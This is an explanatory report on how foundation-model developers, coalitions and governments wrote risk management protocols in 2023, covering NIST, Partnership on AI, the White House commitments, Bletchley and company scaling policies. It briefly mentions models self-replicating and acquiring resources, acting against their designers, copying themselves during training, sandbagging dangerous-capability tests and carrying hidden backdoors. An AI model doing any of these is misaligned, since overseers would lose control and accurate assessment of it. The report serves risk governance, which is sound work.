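# Risk management protocols for foundation models: the state of practice in 2023

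## Background: foundation models and risk management in 2023

Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A risk management protocol for a foundation model is a developer's written procedure for finding, assessing, reducing and monitoring the model's risks, including who makes the decisions. Hardly anyone had written such a protocol before 2023. By December 2023, two leading developers, a non-profit coalition, a university centre and several governments had each published one or guidance on how to write one. Nearly all of these protocols and guidance documents were voluntary, and most date from the last four months of the year.

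### Why foundation models are hard to manage

The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University, where Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, defined it as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, that others can adapt to many different tasks. Self-supervision creates the training task from the raw data, for example by hiding a word in a sentence and having the model guess it, repeated on an enormous scale. The word "foundation" was meant to suggest something unfinished, on which others build the actual product.

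A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, though people used the term more loosely in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July white paper (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model has the dangerous abilities.

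Foundation models have open-ended uses. A model that writes good advertising copy is equally useful to a marketing department and a propagandist, and as Anderljung and colleagues point out, the developer cannot foresee during development which of them will use it. The set of possible tasks is also far too large to test exhaustively. Older standards are poorly suited to such models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models and address narrow systems, and that a key early step in safety standards is to state the system's intended use. That is hard to do for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

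Some of a model's abilities are discovered only after training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor. Users could give it a new task by describing the task in the prompt, an ability that Bommasani and colleagues report its developers had neither trained for nor expected. Users later found that asking a model to reason step by step markedly improved its answers. Years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Giving a model access to a search engine or a calculator also changes what it can do, even though the model itself stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. This matters less for risk management than it might seem, because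 an ability that grows smoothly is just as surprising if no one was measuring it.

Many firms build on the same model. By 2021 almost every leading language system was an adaptation of one of a few base models, such as Google's BERT, and any flaw in a base model passed to every system built on it. In principle, a repair to the base model can also reach all of those systems, but only if the developer still controls the copies. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers, which let whoever holds them run and modify the model), and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month a Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA (trained it further on a small specialised set of examples) in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600.

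### The risk management cycle

Other industries had been managing risk by procedure for decades. A common template is *Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), known as ISO 31000. Under it, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, assesses how likely and how bad each possibility is, treats the risks that exceed the limit, monitors and reports the results, and repeats the process. ISO presents the standard as suitable for an organisation of any size or sector, but no organisation can be certified to it.

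ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes lost profits and even unexpected gains. The safety standards define it as the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for frontier AI, and it is the one used below.

Milk pasteurisation is an example of this cycle, with details here taken from the Oregon Department of Agriculture's *High Temperature Short Time (HTST) Pasteurizer Operator Study Manual* (2022). The first step is to set the acceptable level, which for Grade A pasteurised milk is at most 20,000 bacteria per millilitre and at most 10 coliforms, a group of bacteria that signals contamination. The known sources of microbes include the animal, its manure and bedding, dirty water, dirty equipment and the staff. Assessment means testing the raw milk, which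 in Oregon may contain no more than 80,000 bacteria per millilitre if it comes from a single producer. The treatment is to heat the milk at 72°C for at least 15 seconds, and the pump's speed determines how long the milk stays in the hot tube. A controller monitors the temperature, and if the milk is too cool, a valve called the flow diversion device stops it from going forward. A pen records the valve's position on a chart. The regulator seals the plant's timers so that nobody can secretly adjust them.

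That plant's limit came from outside, and its response to a bad reading was automatic, so no manager had to decide at 71 degrees whether a batch was probably fine. AI companies had no equivalent of either in 2023. US aviation regulators also set a limit, requiring catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison and found that even by early 2025 no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of that kind, and that company policies generally did not draw on the risk management literature.

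Developers needed to do more than copy the methods of the dairy, whose hazards are old and well studied, because a foundation model's hazards are partly unknown when the work starts. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and recommended ten of them, some more strongly than others. They warned that these ten would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, and that developers would also need to test for dangerous abilities.

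### What a developer can act on, and when

Before training, a developer knows the least about its model but has the most freedom to shape it, because it can still choose the training data and the model's size. Anderljung and colleagues suggest avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. Campos and colleagues argue that a company can define its risk scenarios, limits and alarm levels before the final training run, and can use scaling laws (regularities that link computing power to performance) to predict which protections it will need. This leaves mainly measurement and the search for unforeseen risks for later, when delay is expensive. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, which Koessler and Schuett cite, 94% agreed that companies should assess risks before training and 98% that they should do so before release.

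Training is the first stage at which the developer can test the model, by examining partly trained versions, and it can slow or stop the run. The weights are also worth stealing before launch, so controlling access to them matters as much during training as at any later stage.

A developer can release a foundation model without restriction, release it with safeguards such as further training to refuse dangerous requests, or withhold it. It can also let outsiders test the model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with GPT-4 and Claude, giving early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which tested whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help.

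What a developer can do after releasing a model depends on how it was released. A developer that provides access through its own servers can monitor use, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off, but it can do none of this if the weights are public. In notes published in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs of the November summit's expert roundtables said it was impossible to withdraw a dangerous open model after release. Yet developers also learn about a model's abilities by releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "You have to deploy it to a million people" before you discover some of what it can do. They recommend repeating the risk assessment and updating the safeguards whenever important new information about the model's abilities emerges.

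### The year in order

| Date (2023) | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| January | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary |
| March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Not applicable (a product) |
| April | Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, starts its project on shared protocols | Voluntary |
| 21 July | The White House announces commitments by seven companies | Voluntary |
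| September | Eight more companies join (12 September); Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary |
| October | Partnership on AI publishes its guidance for comment | Voluntary |
| 27 October | The UK government publishes *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* | Voluntary |
| 30 October | The G7 countries issue a code of conduct for AI developers | Voluntary |
| 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Binding in part |
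| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park | Political agreement |
| November | Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley publish a profile adapting NIST's framework to general-purpose models | Voluntary |
| December | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Voluntary |

The executive order is the one real exception in the right-hand column. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

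Most of the other authors were frank about the status of their work. NIST wrote its framework at the direction of Congress and described it as voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Partnership on AI's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* argued that voluntary norms were worth having because the technology's full effects were not yet known. The coalition started with release because it believed that how a developer releases a model shapes everything downstream. Its steering committee included people from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and the American Civil Liberties Union. By the summer, its *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* presented the protocols as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it.

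In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK Government conceded that nobody had yet established best practice for frontier AI safety. It described the processes in its paper as a point of reference rather than mandatory policy. Six companies published their own safety policies the same day at the Technology Secretary's request.

### The White House commitments

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

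1. Red-team models, meaning attack them as an adversary would, with both internal and external testers. Areas for attention include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication, and bias.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders, and limit access to staff whose jobs require it.
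4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to tell when audio or images come from AI.
6. Publish reports on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations and the safety tests done.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

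Some of these commitments are much easier to verify than others. An outsider can check whether a company runs a bug bounty program, and researchers later scored the signatories on points like this, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had broken the eighth commitment.

Where the seven companies' commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any on the market when the companies signed. These commitments therefore covered no model already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which the text names. Tim Fist noted in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) that they would also exclude a new system only as capable as GPT-4.

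Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identified a more serious gap. The companies promised to red-team their models but not to do anything in particular with the results. They did not have to show the results to a senior executive before a launch, or hold a model back because of any finding. The companies also did not agree on when to publish weights, and Meta differed from most of the others on this. The Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that there were no details on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

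The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Five days after the announcement, four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

### The Bletchley summit

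The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recorded a first shared understanding of frontier AI's risks. Ministers told the UK Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that companies had agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, and that those attending had endorsed testing before and after release. The UK launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing. By the time of the summit, Inflection had joined the six companies with published safety policies.

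The roundtable notes are more candid than the declaration. The group on misuse judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The group on company policies, chaired by the UK's Technology Secretary, welcomed the developers' progress but called their policies "just the baseline" and no substitute for government standards. It wanted improved policies in place "in months, not years".

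The summit also commissioned a scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that grew into a series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before.

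## What the 2023 guidance asked for and how it was arranged

The 2023 documents give much the same advice. Nearly all of them recommend that developers assess risks before release, have people attack the model to find its weaknesses, protect the weights, describe the model's limits and monitor it after launch. They arrange this advice in quite different ways, and the arrangement determines when a developer has to do extra work. In Partnership on AI's scheme, the list of tasks mostly grows as more people get access to the model, whereas in the company policies it grows when the model shows a dangerous ability, even if nobody outside the company can use it.

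### NIST's four functions and the Berkeley profile

The most general of these documents is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and train staff.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
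- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and how.

The functions are divided into 19 categories, and these into subcategories. Under Map 1.5, for example, an organisation determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate. Most users would set up governance first and then start mapping. After mapping, they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the system. If they go ahead, they test it, deal with the risks, and return to the earlier functions as the system and its uses change. NIST cautions that the actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps, and an organisation may choose only some of the subcategories.

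NIST let users of its framework decide how much risk to accept, with one limit. It said that a company whose system is already doing serious harm, or could cause a catastrophe, should safely stop developing and using it until the danger is under control. The company itself judges whether it has reached that point. NIST had not yet measured whether the framework made AI systems more trustworthy, and planned to work on this later.

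Like the older safety standards, NIST's framework asks for the system's intended purposes (Map 1.1), which suits a foundation model poorly. The Berkeley researchers wrote their profile, a targeted set of practices that builds on NIST's framework, for the developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, list nine practices as the minimum, each attached to one or more NIST subcategories:

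1. Check the steps below at every major decision on whether to proceed with development or deployment (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risks that the company has the information or ability to handle, or can handle much better than others in the supply chain (Govern 2.1).
3. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5).
4. Identify foreseeable uses and misuses, and their effects (Map 1.1).
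5. Identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
6. Red-team the model (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Add controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and gradual increases in scale (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
9. Report the risks to regulators, downstream developers, users and affected communities, as appropriate (Govern 4.2).

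The profile's first practice sets a definite time to act, which NIST's framework mostly lacks. A company would go through the list before committing money to a large training run. The third practice lets the company choose the threshold.

To see how the guidance might work, the paper applied it to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and rated the fulfilment of each step as high, medium, low or unclear. The ratings were based only on public information, and the models were already finished, so "unclear" could mean that the developer had done the work but not published it.

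Barrett and colleagues thought a voluntary standard would not be enough and wanted mandatory standards that regulators could enforce. They cited the upheaval in OpenAI's leadership that autumn as a sign of how fragile commitments are when they depend on executives' support.

### Partnership on AI's 22 guidelines

*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, contains 22 guidelines in four groups. Three groups cover stages of the model's life cycle (research and development, pre-deployment and post-deployment), and the fourth, on societal impact, applies throughout. People from more than 40 institutions helped write the guidance. The 15 named members of the working group included staff of Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidance is meant for any organisation that trains foundation models, even modest ones.

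A developer uses the guidance through a website. It first picks one of three model types:

- **Specialised narrow purpose**, such as a music generator.
- **Advanced narrow and general purpose**, which takes in chatbots, image generators, voice imitators and scientific models.
- **Paradigm-shifting or frontier**, for general-purpose models that significantly advance on the current state of the art.

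The developer then picks one of four release types. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers have access. A research release shares a demonstration or an experimental model that would need much more work before commercial use. Under restricted access, people use the model through an interface that the developer controls, and under open access they can get the weights. Finally, the developer says whether it is releasing a significant update to an existing model, in which case the coalition encourages it to repeat the process. The website displays the guidelines for that combination, dividing most of them into baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further.

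Partnership on AI gave GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples of the middle type of model, but named no product in the most capable type, frontier models. Its only example there was "extremely large multimodal models". As with the White House commitments, the strictest provisions were for the next generation. Under one looser criterion, however, a model could count as frontier if its developer let it carry out commands or act directly in the real world, and a chatbot connected to someone's email would arguably qualify. A developer in doubt was supposed to choose the more capable type, but nobody checked its choice.

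The guidelines cover many topics, including paying data labelers more than the local living wage, measuring energy use and disclosing severe effects expected on jobs. They do not specify any test result that would stop a release. The developer sets up its own oversight bodies, such as an ethics review or an independent safety board, and works out with them when it should not release a model.

### An example: from closed development to restricted release

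Suppose a developer is building a model well beyond anything available. While only its staff and a few invited testers can use the model, eight of the 22 guidelines apply. The other 14 also apply once the company offers it to customers through its own servers.

| Stage | Apply under closed development | Added under restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Scan for new risks; build up from smaller models, testing along the way; find security weaknesses; set up risk oversight | Publish a "pre-systems card" |
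| Pre-deployment | Evaluate the model internally; red-team it | Have outsiders evaluate it; report publicly on the model; give guidance to downstream developers; restrict unsafe uses |
| Post-deployment | None | Monitor use; report incidents; plan how to retire the model; help develop standards for transparency reports |
| Societal impact | Treat data workers fairly; measure environmental effects | Support third-party inspection; assess human rights effects; collect feedback; label synthetic content; disclose severe labour market risks |

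This count relies on the 2024 revision, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which has separate checklists for the two cases. The original website also shows eight headings for a closed frontier model, but the text under the security weaknesses heading is the text for the pre-systems card, apparently by mistake. A reader in 2023 could not have been sure whether the heading or the text applied.

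The timing of the pre-systems card is also a practical problem. Developers are supposed to produce this statement of their planned training data, tests, safety practices and team before research begins. But the website tells developers who plan a phased release to select their current stage and come back when their plans change. A company that did this would select closed development and would not see the card until it moved to restricted release, when the model was already built, unless it had looked up the later list at the start.

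In the original version, some of the eight shared guidelines were also stricter for models with wider access. Hiring outside red-teamers was a recommended practice for closed models but part of the baseline for restricted ones. Only the restricted list included forecasting the model's abilities before building it and trying it out in limited settings before full deployment. The 2024 version used the same wording for all eight in both lists. This may have been an editing mistake, since the definition of restricted access also appears above the checklist for closed models.

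The empty cell in the table is the most questionable part of the scheme. Partnership on AI's revision describes closed models as "directly integrated into products without public release". These models are in use, but their developers have no guideline on monitoring them or reporting incidents.

### The UK's nine processes and the threshold policies

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was meant for the few companies at the frontier and for anyone trying to judge the safety policies those companies were publishing. Officials collected ideas from companies, academics and civil society groups and sorted them into nine processes. Six of these follow the White House commitments: evaluations and red-teaming, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labels for AI-generated material and research on risks. The government added the prevention of misuse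 and the auditing of training data. Researchers who later scored companies against the paper counted 42 practices in it.

The remaining process, "responsible capability scaling", is a procedure for making decisions, and it draws on the other eight for its tests and protections. A company following it would:

1. Assess the risks of a planned model before training it, and again before release.
2. Write down in advance the levels of risk it will not accept, and the protections it would need at each level.
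3. If a model reaches one of those levels, tell the government, add the protections, and reassess the risk that remains.
4. Pause training or reduce access if the protections are not ready.
5. Tell the government again before deployment.

The government also suggested that the company's board should approve the policy and that named individuals should answer for the main decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are both built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company would need stronger protections before going further. They are much narrower than Partnership on AI's guidance and do not cover matters such as data workers' pay. But they attach consequences to test results, which neither NIST nor Partnership on AI did. Each company wrote its own policy and still has considerable discretion, because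 it chooses the thresholds, designs the tests and interprets the results.

The G7's code of conduct is a flat list of eleven actions for organisations developing advanced AI. It begins with assessing and reducing risks throughout the life cycle and ends with the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. Several of the actions in between closely match the White House commitments. The code has no thresholds, and each organisation decides how to carry out the actions.

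The UK government warned that some measures on its list "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". Officials wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could define tests that would detect every risk reliably. Many of the properties they wanted companies to evaluate had no accepted evaluation method, and some of the public authorities meant to receive the companies' reports might not yet exist.

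### What experts thought of the practices

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) between 26 April and 8 May, before most of this guidance was written. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. By "AGI labs" they meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with companies doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 replied (55.4%). About half of the respondents worked at AGI labs, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and non-profits.

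The survey contained 50 statements about what the labs should do, 20 of them optional. Respondents rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average statement had the agreement of 85.2% of respondents, and only 4.6% disagreed with it. These are the practices with the highest and lowest average scores:

| Most agreement | Score | Least agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 |
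| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.8 | Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 0.7 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 | Notify people whom the model will affect negatively | 0.9 |
| Commission external red teams | 1.8 | Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |

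A company can carry out or commission every practice on the left on its own. Most of those on the right require it to tell a rival, a government or the public something before launch, or to give a competitor inside access. These also had positive scores, but experts clearly preferred scrutiny that the company arranges.

Lab staff agreed with the statements more strongly on average (1.54) than respondents from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). They agreed less than the others with two of the more demanding statements. Lab staff averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.0 in civil society and 1.5 in academia. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development if a model showed sufficiently dangerous abilities, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. With groups this small, neither of these two gaps was statistically significant.

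One statement was about adopting a general risk management framework, such as NIST's or ISO 31000. A quarter of respondents (25.5%) answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many of them had never come across these frameworks. If so, a good number of leading AI safety experts did not know the tradition the Berkeley profile drew on.

Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and admit that they probably favoured people they already knew. They kept the statements abstract, without saying when or how a lab should carry out each practice, and they think this raised the level of agreement. They did not ask respondents to explain their answers. The results are good evidence that these ideas had little opposition within a small field, but they cannot show that the practices work or that the same people would have agreed on a concrete version.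 For example, almost everyone wanted third-party audits, but the survey did not settle how much access an auditor should have or what should happen after a bad result.

The survey is also not independent of the guidance that followed. Markus Anderljung, one of its authors, was in Partnership on AI's working group. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind and Anthony Barrett, first author of the Berkeley profile, had both answered the survey and were also in the group. The documents are similar partly because the same people contributed to several of them.

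At a workshop held during the survey, 21 participants discussed obstacles to best practices. A lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did too, and cooperation between labs could raise antitrust problems. Some worried that a risk a company had identified and disclosed could become evidence against it in court.

### Where the documents conflicted

The clearest disagreement is over whether a model needs fewer precautions while its developer keeps it private. Partnership on AI's scheme lists fewer precautions for an unreleased frontier model than for any other type of frontier release. The UK government reasoned that some models could be dangerous even if unreleased, because someone might steal them or they might cause harm in internal use, and that a company might need strong security before its own staff used one. The government's reasoning is more convincing for the most capable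 models, which are the most worth stealing, but the shorter list does little harm for a music generator.

The guidance was more consistent on open release, but the weight given to its benefits varied. Partnership on AI provided no checklist for an open frontier model and advised developers to begin with staged or restricted access. The UK government also saw extra risks in open release, but added that the benefits to researchers might sometimes outweigh them. In the survey, 13.7% of respondents disagreed that labs should keep powerful models closed unless they can demonstrate that opening them is safe enough, one of the highest levels of disagreement with any statement.

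Partnership on AI and the UK government also differed on who should receive information about a model. Partnership on AI's baseline included publishing a "key ingredient list", which could cover the model's computing power, size, architecture and approach to training data, except where publication would be dangerous. The UK government wanted companies to give comparable details to public authorities before training, and was more willing to keep some of them from the public. Its approach relied on the kind of contact with governments that lab staff were lukewarm about.

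A company could therefore follow one document and still fall well short of another. For instance, it could keep to its own thresholds but publish almost nothing about its training data.

Partnership on AI and the UK government both recommended outside audits, though hardly anyone could yet perform them. Partnership on AI called robust third-party auditing an open challenge, and the UK government described the market for it as nascent.

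### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Partnership on AI took public comments on the guidance until 15 January 2024. Many respondents wanted it to cover more than the companies that train models, so the 2024 revision also covers firms that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, with particular attention to open models. The coalition also produced a checklist for general-purpose models released openly, in addition to the two frontier checklists used in the example above.

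In February 2024, UC Berkeley's *NIST 2023 RFI on AI EO* (2024) recommended the Berkeley profile to NIST, which was preparing a generative AI companion to its framework. NIST published the companion in July. The next version of the Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), added material from the companion but hardly changed the nine minimum practices. It also expanded its treatment of several risks, including sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities, and hidden backdoors that may be impossible to remove.

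Parts of this voluntary advice fed into European law. Partnership on AI meant its 2024 checklists to inform the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the final version of which the European Commission published in 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the code's safety and security chapter gives providers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act.

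## Identifying risks and deciding how much to accept

Most of the 2023 guidance told developers to identify their models' risks and decide how much risk to accept, but gave little detail on how to do either. The lists of risks published that year differed widely, and none included a limit on the probability of harm.

### Three lists of risks

Partnership on AI placed the risks it identified on a grid with two axes. One separates known risks, which people have observed and understand reasonably well, from speculative risks, which nobody has observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly. The other separates model risks, which come from the foundation model itself, from application risks, which arise when people use the model or build products on it. Under these definitions, bias in the training data is a model risk, and a user committing fraud is an application risk. The grid has 16 entries, including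 hallucination, hate speech, surveillance, effects on jobs and instructions for making bioweapons.

None of the 16 risks involves a model escaping its developer's control, even though the guidance covers frontier models. The coalition did warn that its illustration was incomplete. The grid also sorts risks by how well people understand them and where they come from, so it doesn't show which ones a developer should deal with first. For example, a catastrophe that has never happened counts as speculative, however likely it is.

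Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) covers only catastrophes. It defines these as events that an AI model directly causes, that would not have happened without the model, and that are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two sources of catastrophe it names are misuse, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and autonomy and replication, where a model spreads and acts against the intentions of its designers or users. Anthropic left bias and misinformation to its other safety work. It also excluded harm in which AI plays an indirect part in a broader social process, though it said this harm mattered too.

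Anthropic said it had concentrated on the sources of risk that it thought were most likely to arise first and that it expected to be able to design reasonable tests for. It did not expect those tests to be comprehensive. This was a practical way to start, but a danger could be left out simply because it was hard to test for.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns" by following new research, watching for misuse and considering whether to add categories. It did not give a method for this search or a way to tell whether the search had been thorough.

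Koessler and Schuett describe a common scheme that divides catastrophic AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Structural risks come from the interaction of economic, political and social forces, as when competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. Anthropic's two sources of risk correspond roughly to misuse and accidents, and omit structural risks. Structural risks are awkward for a company to include in its own protocol, because its decision to release a model may contribute to them. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure.

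### Techniques from other industries

Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 risk assessment techniques in use elsewhere. They dropped many that were designed for hardware failures or for mistakes in routine work, since neither seemed a likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and kept ten:

| Technique | What the company would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Combine a few trends, such as regulation and competition, into several possible futures and look for the risks in each | Little evidence that the scenarios come true |
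| Fishbone method | Start with a bad event and keep asking how it could happen | Ignores feedback loops |
| Typologies and taxonomies | Sort risks into categories and look for gaps | Slow to develop and rarely complete |
| Causal mapping | Draw arrows between events to show how they affect one another | Usually gives no likelihoods |
| Delphi technique | Collect experts' forecasts anonymously over several rounds | Unreliable for unprecedented events |
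| Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how each event would change the odds of the others | Complicated, and may neglect extreme outcomes |
| Bow-tie analysis | Map the causes and consequences of an event, with the controls on each | Assumes simple chains of cause and effect |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Work out how controls could fail, including through their interactions | Hard to learn and not standardised |
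| Checklists | Have staff answer set questions before routine decisions | Staff may fill them in superficially |
| Risk matrices | Rate each risk for likelihood and severity and rank the results | Ratings depend on how finely the company divides its risks |

They recommended taxonomies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices most strongly.

A bow-tie diagram puts an undesired event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the event is a user getting around the limit on requests to a language model. On the left, the user might open several accounts, steal other people's access keys or use one key on several devices. The company adds controls that could block these causes, such as stronger authentication and a cap on devices per key. On the right, the user might collect a huge number of the model's answers and train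 a rival model on them. Controls on this side include automatic alerts for unusual activity, human review and suspending the account.

Drawing the diagram reveals a weakness in the right-hand controls. Suspending an account doesn't remove answers the user has already copied, so the company has to catch the activity early or rely on the left-hand controls. Koessler and Schuett also apply the method to a model copying itself during training, where the reactive controls include automated searches for copies. They warn that a company would need to guard some of these diagrams closely, since they would show an attacker what to target.

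The Delphi technique produces estimates from a panel of experts. Before training a model, the company would give the panel its planned data, computing power and architecture, along with the dangerous abilities of similar models. Suppose it asks five experts how likely the model is to be able to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and they answer 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 40%. The organiser circulates the answers and reasoning without names, and the group learns that the expert who said 40% had noticed thousands of laboratory manuals in the planned training data. In the next round, the other four raise their estimates to between 10% and 20%. Simply averaging the first answers would have given 11% without alerting anyone to the manuals. The company can now remove them or prepare safeguards before it spends money on training.

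A Delphi exercise usually takes two to four rounds and can last from a few days to several months. Outside experts need confidential information to take part effectively, and some won't sign a non-disclosure agreement. The method's near-term forecasts are usually more accurate than those from averaging individual judgments or from unstructured group discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which a panel predicted whether each of 18 scenarios for the American mental health profession would occur over 30 years and was right about 14.

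The results can go into a risk matrix, typically a grid with three to five levels of likelihood on one side and three to five of severity on the other. The company might decide that it must always act on a risk in the corner for the highest likelihood and severity. But the way it divides up its risks can distort the ranking. If it lists "terrorist attack with a new pathogen" as one risk, it may land in that corner. If it lists 20 separate routes to such an attack, each will look less likely and may fall outside it, though the total danger is the same. Where nobody can estimate likelihood, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, based on how good the existing controls are.

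None of these techniques tells a company how much risk to accept. Koessler and Schuett left that question to further research.

### Campos's critique

In October 2023, Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies for about ten months, published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He argued that the new company policies were a weak version of the risk management that other industries already did better. He criticized Anthropic's policy and the general template for such policies from ARC Evals, the testing team at the Alignment Research Center. He supported testing models and setting conditions for continuing, but he wanted companies to assess risks first and then use tests to monitor them. He thought the policies used tests in place of that assessment.

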